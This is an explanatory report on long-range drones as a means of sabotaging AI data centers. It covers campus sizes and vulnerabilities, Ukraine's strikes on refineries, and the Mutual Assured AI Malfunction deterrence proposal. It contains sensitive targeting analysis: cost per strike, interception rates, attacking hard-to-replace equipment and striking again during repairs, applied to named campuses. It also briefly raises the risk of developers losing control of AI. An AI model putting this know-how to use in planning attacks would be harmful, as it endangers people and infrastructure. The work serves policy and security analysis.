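# Long-range drones and autonomous strikes as means of sabotaging data centers

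## Large data centers, attack drones and what makes a threat credible

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers, along with the power, cooling and network links they need. Email, card payments and maps run in data centers, as do AI models, both during training and when the public uses them. Data centers became military targets in 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the autumn.

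Those attacks are the closest thing so far to a test of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a March 2025 proposal. Under MAIM, rival states would deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with attacks on data centers as a last resort. Whether a government would believe that threat depends partly on how much damage drones can do to very large buildings, and partly on the consequences for the state that sends them.

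### AI campuses in 2026

The chips in a data center sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Chips that train an AI model exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioning can cool ordinary racks, but at that density most AI halls need liquid running through metal plates on the chips, plus large machinery to pass the heat to the outside air. Power comes from the public grid, gas turbines on the site, or both, with diesel generators for outages.

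An ordinary cloud site rents its servers to many businesses, so the public quickly notices when it fails because payments stop working and apps won't load. A purpose-built AI campus may spend weeks or months on a single training run, the continuous computation that produces a model. If the campus lost power, its owner would lose time and money, but the public might notice very little. Many sites do both kinds of work. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, includes in this mixed group two of the sites that Ukraine struck in October 2026, both owned by the Russian internet company Yandex.

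The largest known AI data center by power is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which draws on satellite pictures, regulatory filings and press reports, estimates the campus's server power at 1,037 megawatts and its cost at $39.3 billion. Amazon cools the campus with air, making it an exception to the rule about liquid cooling. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, is second at 946 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is third, with 824 megawatts and a cost of $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. New Carlisle and Abilene both cost about $38 billion per gigawatt, and computing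 equipment is the largest part of that cost.

Computing power is already quite concentrated. Epoch AI covers 96 sites worldwide with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of server power, and the three largest account for nearly a fifth of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so these figures go out of date quickly. The same page puts a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This is only one Chinese site, but it is a reason to doubt that American and Chinese data centers would be equally tempting targets.

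The time needed to build these data centers is a rough upper limit on how long a total loss would last. At New Carlisle, crews began clearing land in February 2024, the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, and all 18 were running by about October 2026. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from cleared land to full operation. The large facilities that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The AI company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster faster, in 122 days.

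That ceiling assumes that the owner can buy the chips again. Yandex may not be able to, because the supercomputers in its damaged sites ran on American-designed processors that Russia cannot easily replace. Total loss is also an extreme case. New Carlisle has 18 buildings, worth roughly $2 billion each, which came into service in batches over 16 months. An attack that wrecked one of them would cause very expensive damage but might leave most of the campus intact.

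Companies build data centers where they can get electricity, which limits their choice of country as well as town. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of generating capacity in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but around 90 percent in the United Kingdom. Martin contrasts data centers, which can't be moved once built, with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of the United Kingdom in October 2026.

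Owners also cannot hide a large data center. The cooling equipment alone is usually big enough to identify from orbit, and researchers follow construction building by building without visiting the sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* rates commercial satellite images as good evidence of construction progress and rough capacity, but no evidence of which chips are inside. Outsiders often don't know who is using the processing capacity either. A rival government can therefore find a campus fairly easily but still not know whether a worrying training run is under way there.

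Owners guard data centers mostly against people on foot. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists high fences, controlled entrances and cameras as defenses against spies and saboteurs.

### Drones and missiles

The word "drone" now covers so many machines that calling something a drone gives little idea of what it can do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the security analyst Lauren Kahn prefer to sort drones by the older weapon each one replaces and by how serious its loss would be. For attacks on data centers, one-way attack drones, first-person-view (FPV) drones and missiles matter most.

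A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and is destroyed when it hits its target. Long-range models do the job of a cruise missile more cheaply. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2 and American engineers copied to make LUCAS. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, by Horowitz and Kahn, gives the Shahed-136 a price of $20,000 to $50,000 and a range of up to 2,000 kilometers. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometers, a warhead of 40 to 90 kilograms and a speed of about 185 kilometers an hour. That is slow for a weapon, and defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down as many as 80 percent of a wave, so attackers compensate by sending many drones.

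First-person-view (FPV) drones are much smaller. A pilot wearing video goggles steers one through its camera, and some cost only a few hundred dollars to build from commercial parts. They carry small charges, and armies use them against vehicles, troops and parked aircraft. The pilot needs an unbroken link to the drone, and an enemy can jam a radio link. Many Ukrainian FPV drones therefore trail a fiber-optic cable, which limits them to about 20 kilometers, as Horowitz and Kahn explain in Asia Times. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 suggests that FPV drones could threaten a data center deep inside a country despite their short range.

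More drones now fall between the two classes. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that Ukraine now attacks Russian supply lines with large numbers of strike drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometers and cost thousands of dollars each.

Missiles do far more damage than drones but are much more expensive. The American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $3.64 million, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, the US Navy's page on the weapon. That is roughly the price of a hundred Shaheds. The Tomahawk flies about 1,600 kilometers and carries a warhead of some 450 kilograms. In Navy Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (2026), the defense analyst Mark Cancian estimates that its warhead gives it 10 to 20 times the effect of a drone. By Reed's heavier figures for the Shahed, the Tomahawk's warhead is only 5 to 11 times as heavy as the drone's. Either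 way, one drone does limited damage to a large building, so an attacker who wants to do more has to hit it with several.

Cheap drones can still cost less than missiles for each target struck. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it strikes, against about $1 million with its most cost-effective missile. At $35,000 a drone, a price that Horowitz and Kahn use, that would mean about ten launches per target struck. The comparison counts every target struck, even if the damage is light, so it overstates the drone's advantage when the attacker wants to put a building out of action for months.

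### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a drone navigates, finds its target or attacks without a human controlling it at that moment. Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely cited scheme is probably the US Defense Department's, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The scheme classifies weapons by the human's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

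A person remotely steers the least autonomous drones, such as basic FPV drones, all the way to the target. The American rules for autonomous weapons do not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand. Next is the semi-autonomous weapon, with a "human in the loop", where a person selects the target and the machine does the rest. A Shahed that follows inertial and satellite guidance to a place somebody chose before launch seems to belong in this category. A weapon with a "human on the loop" can engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets with no further intervention once it is switched on. The Defense Department uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" only for this last kind.

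Drones in current use mostly have low levels of autonomy, but those levels are rising. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes AI that improves particular functions, such as recognizing a target or navigating the last stretch, without making the drone fully autonomous. It also notes that Ukraine's military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, which can mislead people reading the news. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the current capability "task-level autonomy". Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is also moving incrementally toward machines that make decisions for themselves.

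The highest level of autonomy, in which a weapon chooses its own target, may matter less for attacks on data centers than it sounds. A weapon needs that ability when the target moves or its location isn't known beforehand, but a campus that took two years to build stays in a known place. Lower forms of autonomy matter more, because a drone that doesn't depend on a constant link to a pilot is harder to stop by jamming.

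### The vocabulary of deterrence

Cold War strategists distinguished two ways to deter someone from acting. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm them in return. Iran's security chief used it in October 2026, warning that data centers in the Gulf would be targets if the fighting there resumed. Deterrence by denial means making the act look unlikely to succeed. Missile defenses around Gulf data centers, which the former US official Chris McGuire has suggested, would work this way. A threat to wreck a rival's AI project has elements of both, because carrying it out would keep the rival from getting its model and cost the rival a great deal of money.

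A threat is credible to the extent that the threatened party believes the other side can and will carry it out. For example, a state might have drones that could easily reach a nuclear-armed rival's data center campus, but the rival might dismiss the threat, confident that nobody would risk a war over a data center.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. It was easy in Bahrain in March 2026, when Iran's Fars News Agency announced on Telegram that the strike on Amazon's data center there had been deliberate. Deniability is an attacker's ability to disown an attack without being disproved, or at least without being punished. If several armies fly near-copies of the same drone, a government can blame somebody else for its own strike, and may avoid punishment even when few people believe the denial.

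Making a threat credible makes an attack harder to deny. To be believed, a state has to let its rival know what it is able and willing to do, which it would rather hide if it wants to escape retaliation.

### Four questions for every attack

The attacks since 2024 differ in target, weapon and politics, and the same four questions make them comparable.

1. **Could the attacker reach the site?** Distance comes first. A Shahed launched from Iran can cross the Gulf, while no drone of that class could fly from Russia or China to Indiana. Then come the defenses, and how many drones got past them.
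2. **How long was it out of use?** The answer for the building can differ from the answer for the service. Customers may be back online within days from another site while the one that burned stays shut for months. For a training run, what counts is how much time the owner lost.
3. **Was the attacker known?** It matters who knew, how soon, and whether they learned it from evidence or from a boast.
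4. **What did the attack cost the attacker afterward?** Retaliation counts here, and so do sanctions and lost friends. This is the hardest of the four to answer, because the states that have struck data centers so far were already at war with the country they hit or with its allies, and one more strike added little to the bill. A state that attacked a rival's AI campus in peacetime would be starting from zero.

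## Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian refineries, 2024 to 2026

Ukraine has been attacking Russian oil refineries with long-range drones since early 2024. The 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants was a single raid, but this campaign has lasted long enough for observers to track individual sites as they are damaged, repaired and attacked again. Like data centers, refineries are large, expensive, impossible to move and easy to find.

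A refinery first heats crude oil and separates it by distillation, a stage called primary refining. Other units then turn the separated parts into gasoline and diesel that meet legal standards. Drones that stop one unit may leave the rest of the plant running, so the number of refineries hit is a poor measure of how much fuel production a country has lost.

### From the first strikes to a fuel crisis

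The first sustained strikes ran from January to early April 2024. Ukraine attacked more than 15 refineries, according to Vakulenko's *How Serious Are Ukrainian Drone Attacks for Russia?* (2024). The drones could already reach targets more than 1,000 kilometers away, according to S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2024), but Vakulenko estimated that 40 percent of Russian refining was still out of range. At their peak, the attacks had knocked out 14 percent of Russia's primary refining capacity, according to calculations in Reuters' *Factbox-Russian refineries targeted by Ukraine’s drones*. Repairs soon reduced that to about 10 percent, as Euromaidan Press reported, and Ukraine paused its refinery strikes after April 2.

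Ukraine began a bigger wave of attacks in August 2025, hitting 16 refineries in two months, several of them more than once. Those plants made up 38 percent of Russia's refining capacity, and some news outlets reported that Russia had lost that much of its refining. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*, treats the figure as an upper limit, because it would be true only if every plant had been running at full capacity, shut down completely and stayed shut. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* puts the loss at about half that. It also cites the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, as saying that drones were by then flying up to 2,000 kilometers into Russia. EnergyNow (2025) reported that in October the International Energy Agency expected the damage to hold down Russian refining until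 at least mid-2026.

After a break in January 2026, Ukraine resumed its attacks in mid-March with much greater intensity, at first against oil export terminals. These strikes had little effect. Two weeks of attacks on the Baltic port of Ust-Luga severely damaged five of its 54 tanks, and by late April Russia was exporting more crude by sea than usual. Ukraine then switched to refineries and attacked them 26 times in April and May, according to *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026). In May, Novaya Gazeta Europe calculated that 32 percent of Russian refining was offline (*Ukrainian drones have knocked out nearly a third of Russia's oil refining*, 2026).

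Drones shut down at least 26 refineries between January and July, and seven were still shut in August, according to an S&P Global assessment cited in The Insider's *Running on empty*. By then Ukraine said it had hit Russia's largest refinery, more than 2,500 kilometers away, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. More than half of Russia's regions ran short of gasoline that summer, Grojec found in *Russia Is Grappling With Its Worst Nationwide Fuel Shortages In Years*.

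Russian oil refining had its steepest fall so far in November. By the middle of the month, strikes had disrupted or halted work at 15 of the country's 35 largest refineries, two industry sources told Reuters, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026). The sources estimated that Russia was refining about 400,000 metric tons of oil a day, compared with more than 700,000 in late October and a peacetime capacity of 930,000. Gasoline output in November was about 20 percent short of domestic demand, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). The share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90 percent to 49 percent in under three weeks, according to an app that collects drivers' reports.

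### Damage and lost output

At first, the strikes reduced Russia's refinery output far less than its refining capacity. BNN Bloomberg (2024) found that Russia was refining nearly as much oil in March 2024 as in early February, although drones had taken up to 900,000 barrels a day of capacity offline. The gap between lost capacity and lost output has since narrowed a lot.

| Period | Capacity out of use | Fall in oil refined | Reported by |
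|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 14 percent | Little or none | Reuters, BNN Bloomberg |
| Autumn 2025 | 20 percent | 3 to 6 percent | Kyiv Post |
| Late July 2026 | 45 percent on paper, over 30 percent in practice | 25 to 30 percent | The Insider, partly from the Financial Times |

These estimates use different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Vakulenko estimates a fall of up to 9 percent for August and September 2025.

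Russia withstood the early attacks largely because it had spare refining capacity. Its plants can nominally refine 327 million tons of oil a year but refine 270 million at most, which leaves about a sixth of the capacity idle. When drones stopped one plant, others refined more. Russia uses only about 120 million tons of oil products a year and exports the rest. From autumn 2025, the government also let companies sell lower-standard gasoline at the pump, so a product they had mostly exported could be used as motor fuel.

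Most hits also stop only part of a plant. Vakulenko estimates that if a refinery loses one of two identical distillation columns, it will probably make about 30 percent less gasoline, because refineries tend to have more distillation capacity than their later stages can use.

Russia repairs its damaged refineries, but Ukraine has struck some of them again during or after the repairs. Several drones hit the Volgograd refinery on August 13 and 14, 2025, and it was back in full operation by August 25. Ukraine hit it twice more in September. *Hitting diesel* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that an attack on November 13, 2026, made the refinery halt refining for the fourth time that year. Drones also set fire to the refinery in Perm, more than 1,500 kilometers from Ukraine (AP, 2026), in late July. They struck it again in August and on September 25, just as the repairs were due to end. One industry monitor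 quoted in IntelliNews' *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* was already calling this cycle of damage and repair routine that summer.

Damaged distillation units usually return to service within weeks, but more complex units can take months, partly because Western companies supplied much of the technology and sanctions now keep them from selling parts. According to The Moscow Times (2025), Russia's energy minister has acknowledged that sanctions make the delays worse. Some compatible parts now come through China. It's not clear how much of the delay is due to dependence on imports. Vakulenko writes that Russia makes most of the damaged units itself, but that the complex ones need imported parts.

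Ukrainian planners told the Financial Times in 2026 that they now target the equipment that is hardest and most expensive to replace. They also attack restored plants again before production stabilizes.

Of the refineries hit in the campaign, the one at Kapotnya, in Moscow, was expected to stay shut the longest. In 2020 its owner had replaced many older processing units with two large ones close together, which made economic sense in peacetime. Drones hit one on June 12, 2026 and the other on June 18. Industry sources expected the plant to stay shut for at least six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026). Sinara Investment Bank estimated that repairs could take up to a year and cost $1 billion.

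Repeated strikes also wear a plant out. Each forced shutdown and restart cools and reheats the equipment, and emergency repairs leave it weaker than before. Drones had attacked the Ryazan refinery 15 times by June 2026, and Vakulenko admits that outsiders don't know how close such plants are to failing. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that by May 2026, the Russian refineries that could have made up for lost output elsewhere were themselves damaged or shut.

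Even so, Russian refining recovered quickly when the strikes let up. In the summer of 2026 refineries processed an average of about 3.8 million barrels a day, according to the data company Kpler, against a normal level of 5.3 to 5.5 million. In August The Insider expected refining to stay 10 to 15 percent below earlier years' levels even if the attacks stopped. By the end of October, after a lull of a few weeks, it had reached about 5 million barrels a day, or 6 to 9 percent below normal, a smaller shortfall than forecast. The November strikes then undid the repairs in about three weeks.

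### Disputed figures

Both governments have reasons to distort the figures, since Ukraine wants its allies to see results and Russia wants its public to stay calm. In late September 2026 Russia classified its last public data on refinery output, so outsiders now depend on industry sources and analysts' models.

Ukraine's figures are usually among the highest. In October its defense ministry said 51 percent of capacity was disabled, which PBS News' *Ukraine claims its strikes have taken out more than half* (2026) says cannot be independently verified. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing* reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that output has fallen 55.4 percent since January. But some of the disagreement is over whether to measure disabled capacity or the fall in fuel production. The Ukrainian General Staff's figure for early July, 42.74 percent of capacity, was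 slightly lower than the 45 percent "on paper" that the Financial Times estimated a few weeks later, and would be misleading only if someone took it for the fall in production.

Independent analysts also disagree. In August Vakulenko estimated that refining had fallen by 25 to 28 percent, while the economic commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev put the loss at 65 to 70 percent. Meduza's *Is Russia’s fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026) summarizes their debate. The head of Russia's main business lobby gave a figure of 25 to 30 percent. He had little reason to exaggerate the losses, but he may have had reason to understate them. The Financial Times figures also support the lower estimate, so Vakulenko was probably close for that month.

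Interception figures are less informative. Russia's defense ministry announces how many drones its forces have shot down, such as the 33 in one night that Arab News' *US announces new sanctions against Russia’s two biggest oil companies* mentions, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many flew. Vakulenko writes that the Ukrainian company Firepoint makes about 100 of its FP-1 drones a day and that about 10 percent reach their targets. Russia didn't necessarily shoot down the other 90 percent, since drones also crash, lose their way or are jammed.

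An attacker can afford to lose most of its drones if they are cheap. In 2024 Vakulenko estimated that repairs cost tens or even hundreds of times as much as the drones, including the ones that never arrived. The Moscow refinery, which at least six drones hit in June, seems to be at the top of that range. If one in ten got through, Ukraine launched about 60. At $50,000 each, the top of the price range for a Shahed, they would have cost $3 million, compared with perhaps $1 billion for repairs.

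The average strike looks less cost-effective. According to estimates in The Insider, Ukraine launched more than 5,000 long-range drones in the first half of August 2026 and hit at least 43 infrastructure sites. That is nearly 120 drones per site, or about $6 million at the same assumed price. Repairing one complex unit at a large refinery can cost $50 million to $100 million, so a strike that wrecks one still costs Ukraine far less than the repair costs Russia. But many hits do only minor damage, and some of the 5,000 drones surely had other targets.

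### American complaints about oil prices

The United States, Ukraine's most important backer for much of the war, has objected to the campaign on and off since it began. In March 2024 American officials reportedly warned Kyiv that the strikes could drive up the world oil price. In April Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told a Senate committee that the strikes could affect the global energy situation and that Ukraine would do better to attack military targets. Ukraine's pause after April 2 apparently followed this criticism, which came in an American election year.

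The American position then changed more than once. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the strikes might create room for negotiations, and President Trump called them an escalation that could help end the war, according to Argus Media's *US says Ukraine's Russia strikes could end war* (2026). Russia banned diesel exports the same day. About a week later, American diesel passed $5 a gallon, according to Axios' *Russia roils global market for diesel* (2026). By October, with midterm elections three weeks away, Trump was blaming Ukraine for high energy prices, according to PBS News' *Ukraine disputes Trump's claim of energy ceasefire* (2026). The war with Iran had raised prices before the refinery strikes did, so Ukraine was at most part of the cause.

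Trump suspended sanctions on Russian diesel on October 9. Two days later, he announced a truce on energy targets that neither side had confirmed. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said the truce was news to him but still held off on striking refineries, according to *Zelenskyy Accuses Russia Of Breaking Trump's Cease-Fire On Energy Strikes* (Raufoglu, 2026). Russia kept attacking Ukrainian power plants. The truce collapsed, and Ukraine resumed regular refinery strikes in late October, Meduza reported.

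The strikes therefore hurt Ukraine mainly by straining relations with its allies. Russia was already attacking Ukraine daily and had little left to threaten it with short of nuclear weapons. American pressure also led to the October lull, which gave Russian repair crews time to restart plants.

### From refineries to data centers

The campaign's most applicable lesson for data centers is that a country can keep hitting large fixed sites deep inside a much bigger neighbor for months. Enough drones got through the air defenses around Moscow, the heaviest in Russia, to shut the refinery there. Vakulenko explains that an attacker can redirect drones to a weakly defended plant much faster than the defender can move its air defenses, which would apply to any country with many sites to protect. Ukraine has since attacked data centers at long range too, including Yandex's. But Ukraine launches from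 a bordering country, and the United States has no hostile neighbor, so the refinery campaign is better evidence about data centers in Russia, Europe or the Gulf than about those in the United States.

The campaign suggests that one raid is unlikely to stop an AI project. A single attack usually disrupted a refinery for only days or weeks. To delay a rival by a year, a state would have to do the kind of damage Ukraine did in Moscow or attack repeatedly. Repeated attacks were easier for Ukraine because it was already at war.

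Refineries also burn far more easily than data centers. Falling drone debris set fire to a tank farm in Yaroslavl. Apart from the diesel for its generators, a data center holds mostly electronics, so a small warhead would probably do less damage beyond the spot it hit. Refinery damage is easier to check as well. Vakulenko could follow the fires on NASA maps, and drivers reported empty filling stations through an app. An attacker might struggle to find out whether a strike on an AI campus had stopped the training run inside.

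Crews can repair a damaged refinery unit, although it may not work as well afterward. The owner of a wrecked rack of AI chips has to buy a new one, and export controls could make that as hard for a Russian or Chinese company as finding Western parts is for Russian refiners.

AI developers probably have no spare capacity comparable to Russia's idle refineries, because a company short of computing power has little reason to leave a sixth of it unused. But it could move chips from paying customers to the training run, much as Russia kept fuel at home by banning exports.

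## The March 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Ukraine attacked refineries to weaken a country it was already fighting. Under MAIM, countries at peace would sabotage each other's AI projects or threaten to do so.

The proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making countries more competitive, but MAIM drew most of the criticism.

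The idea of bombing data centers predates this proposal. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that the countries that signed should be willing to enforce the moratorium with airstrikes on rogue data centers, as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, expect rivals to act without an agreement.

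### Why a rival would resort to sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja write that such a state might even be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

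The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and the developer's good intentions do little to change that.

The leap could also be sudden. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors without human help. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A rival that waited for proof could be too late, so MAIM depends on acting before there is proof.

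Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easy because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that wants to dominate therefore has to assume that its rivals will wreck its AI project before it is finished. If it understands this, it will hold back, and its rivals will hold back for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the "default regime" because, in their view, it already exists and needs no treaty.

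The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have retaliated with its own. Under MAIM, a state strikes first instead of retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American use of preemption against Iran's nuclear program.

Critics especially doubt the sudden leap. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who both worked at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If that is right, there may never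 be a moment when bombing a data center looks worth the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a six-month gap means little once a recursion begins. Nobody can settle this in advance, and Mazarr acknowledges that deterrence depends less on who is right than on what governments believe.

### From espionage to attacks on data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a ladder, from the quietest to the most violent:

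1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers visibly disrupt a data center or its power supply.
4. **Kinetic attack.** The state physically attacks data centers.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

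*Superintelligence Strategy* describes physical attacks on data centers as "likely unnecessary" because quieter measures should be enough. In a list of questions and answers, it also says that it does not advocate such attacks, and presents them as something leaders might consider if everything else had failed.

The argument still relies on the threat of physical attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that data centers give off too much heat to be easily built underground, so they remain vulnerable to conventional weapons. A company that fixed its computer security would still have a very large building in a known place. The threat of a strike may therefore matter most if AI companies become good at stopping spies and hackers.

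*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives a longer list. It places conventional missile strikes above cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage and the assassination of researchers, and below two uses of nuclear weapons. He expects each step up the list to be much less likely than the one before. Delaney, a critic of the plan, therefore agrees with its supporters that a physical strike is much less likely than a cyberattack.

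### Keeping data centers exposed

Both sides will feel threatened only if their data centers stay vulnerable. Some of the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore sounds odd coming from people concerned with national security.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large AI data centers in remote places. This follows the Cold War principle of city avoidance, under which the superpowers kept missile silos away from large populations. An attack on a remote campus would kill fewer people and would be less likely to start a war. A government could also order it more easily, which makes the threat more believable. Companies gain nothing from making an attack on their own property more acceptable, and they have not followed this advice consistently. One campus is in the small town of New Carlisle, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis.

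Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a state could bury its data centers to protect them, but they estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build. That would lengthen construction of Abilene's first building from 16 months to roughly four to seven years. During that time, a rival could build several ordinary data centers or sabotage the construction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also suggests that states agree not to fortify their data centers. It cites as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain open to attack. The precedent is mixed, since the treaty lasted 30 years but the United States then withdrew. An agreement about data centers would also have to bind private companies, which have shareholders and insurers to satisfy.

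Transparency is meant to prevent mistakes. A state that can threaten sabotage can demand inspections in return for not attacking, so it doesn't have to rely on spies alone. Inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots for the public, and AI might eventually help them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that location checks could show where the chips are.

The paper discusses drones as a matter of military strength, in its chapter on competitiveness rather than in its discussion of sabotage. It recommends that states secure their drone supply chains and that rivals have hotlines to keep incidents from escalating. When the paper came out, Ukraine had been hitting refineries with cheap drones for more than a year, but no state had yet used them in a campaign against data centers. MIRI's essay lists drones, hypersonic missiles and space-based weapons among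 those a state might use against a rival's computing hardware. Abecassis doubts that any of these weapons could hit enough of that hardware.

### Unclear red lines

A red line is an act that a state has said it will not tolerate. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI, because the United States could move toward superintelligence in steps that were each too small to justify a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the main commentary from RAND, similarly objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

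Abecassis thinks the red line that Hendrycks prefers, fully automated AI research, is too late. By then the rival may be very close to a decisive weapon, and some people expect the remaining work to take only days or weeks. It is also hard to tell when the line has been crossed, because AI's contribution to research grows gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation by themselves would be recognizable, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Talks between governments could make the line clearer over time. If talks failed,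 a state could use a small act of sabotage to tell its rival that it had gone too far.

The point about ambiguity is a good one, because vague threats can restrain people. Delaney, who had raised the objection himself, includes the point in his review and adds his own example. NATO has no clear threshold for shooting down Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot them down.

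But a blackout and a jet in foreign airspace are both easy to notice, while automated research would take place inside a building that looked no different from orbit. A vague threat also doesn't help the government making it decide whether to carry it out. That government needs its own threshold and has to be confident that the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja have shown that a vague threat can deter, but they haven't shown how a government would know when to launch drones or missiles.

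Tying the threat to automated research does help answer another of RAND's objections. Rehman and his co-authors argue that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. That would be true if the threat covered all advanced AI. But a state that only had to avoid a recursion could keep its data centers and go on selling AI services, so it would have much more to lose from an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja make the related point that the threat could push a determined rival toward less risky methods even if it didn't stop the project. On this objection, their argument is stronger than RAND's.

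Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which outsiders could check far more easily. But the campuses in Indiana, Memphis and Abilene would probably be over any such line already. A government that adopted it would be threatening ordinary businesses, and both countries would have to give up a lot of AI that nobody considers dangerous.

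### Poor knowledge of a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest account of this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The article is one of the better criticisms of Hendrycks's plan, and it appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.

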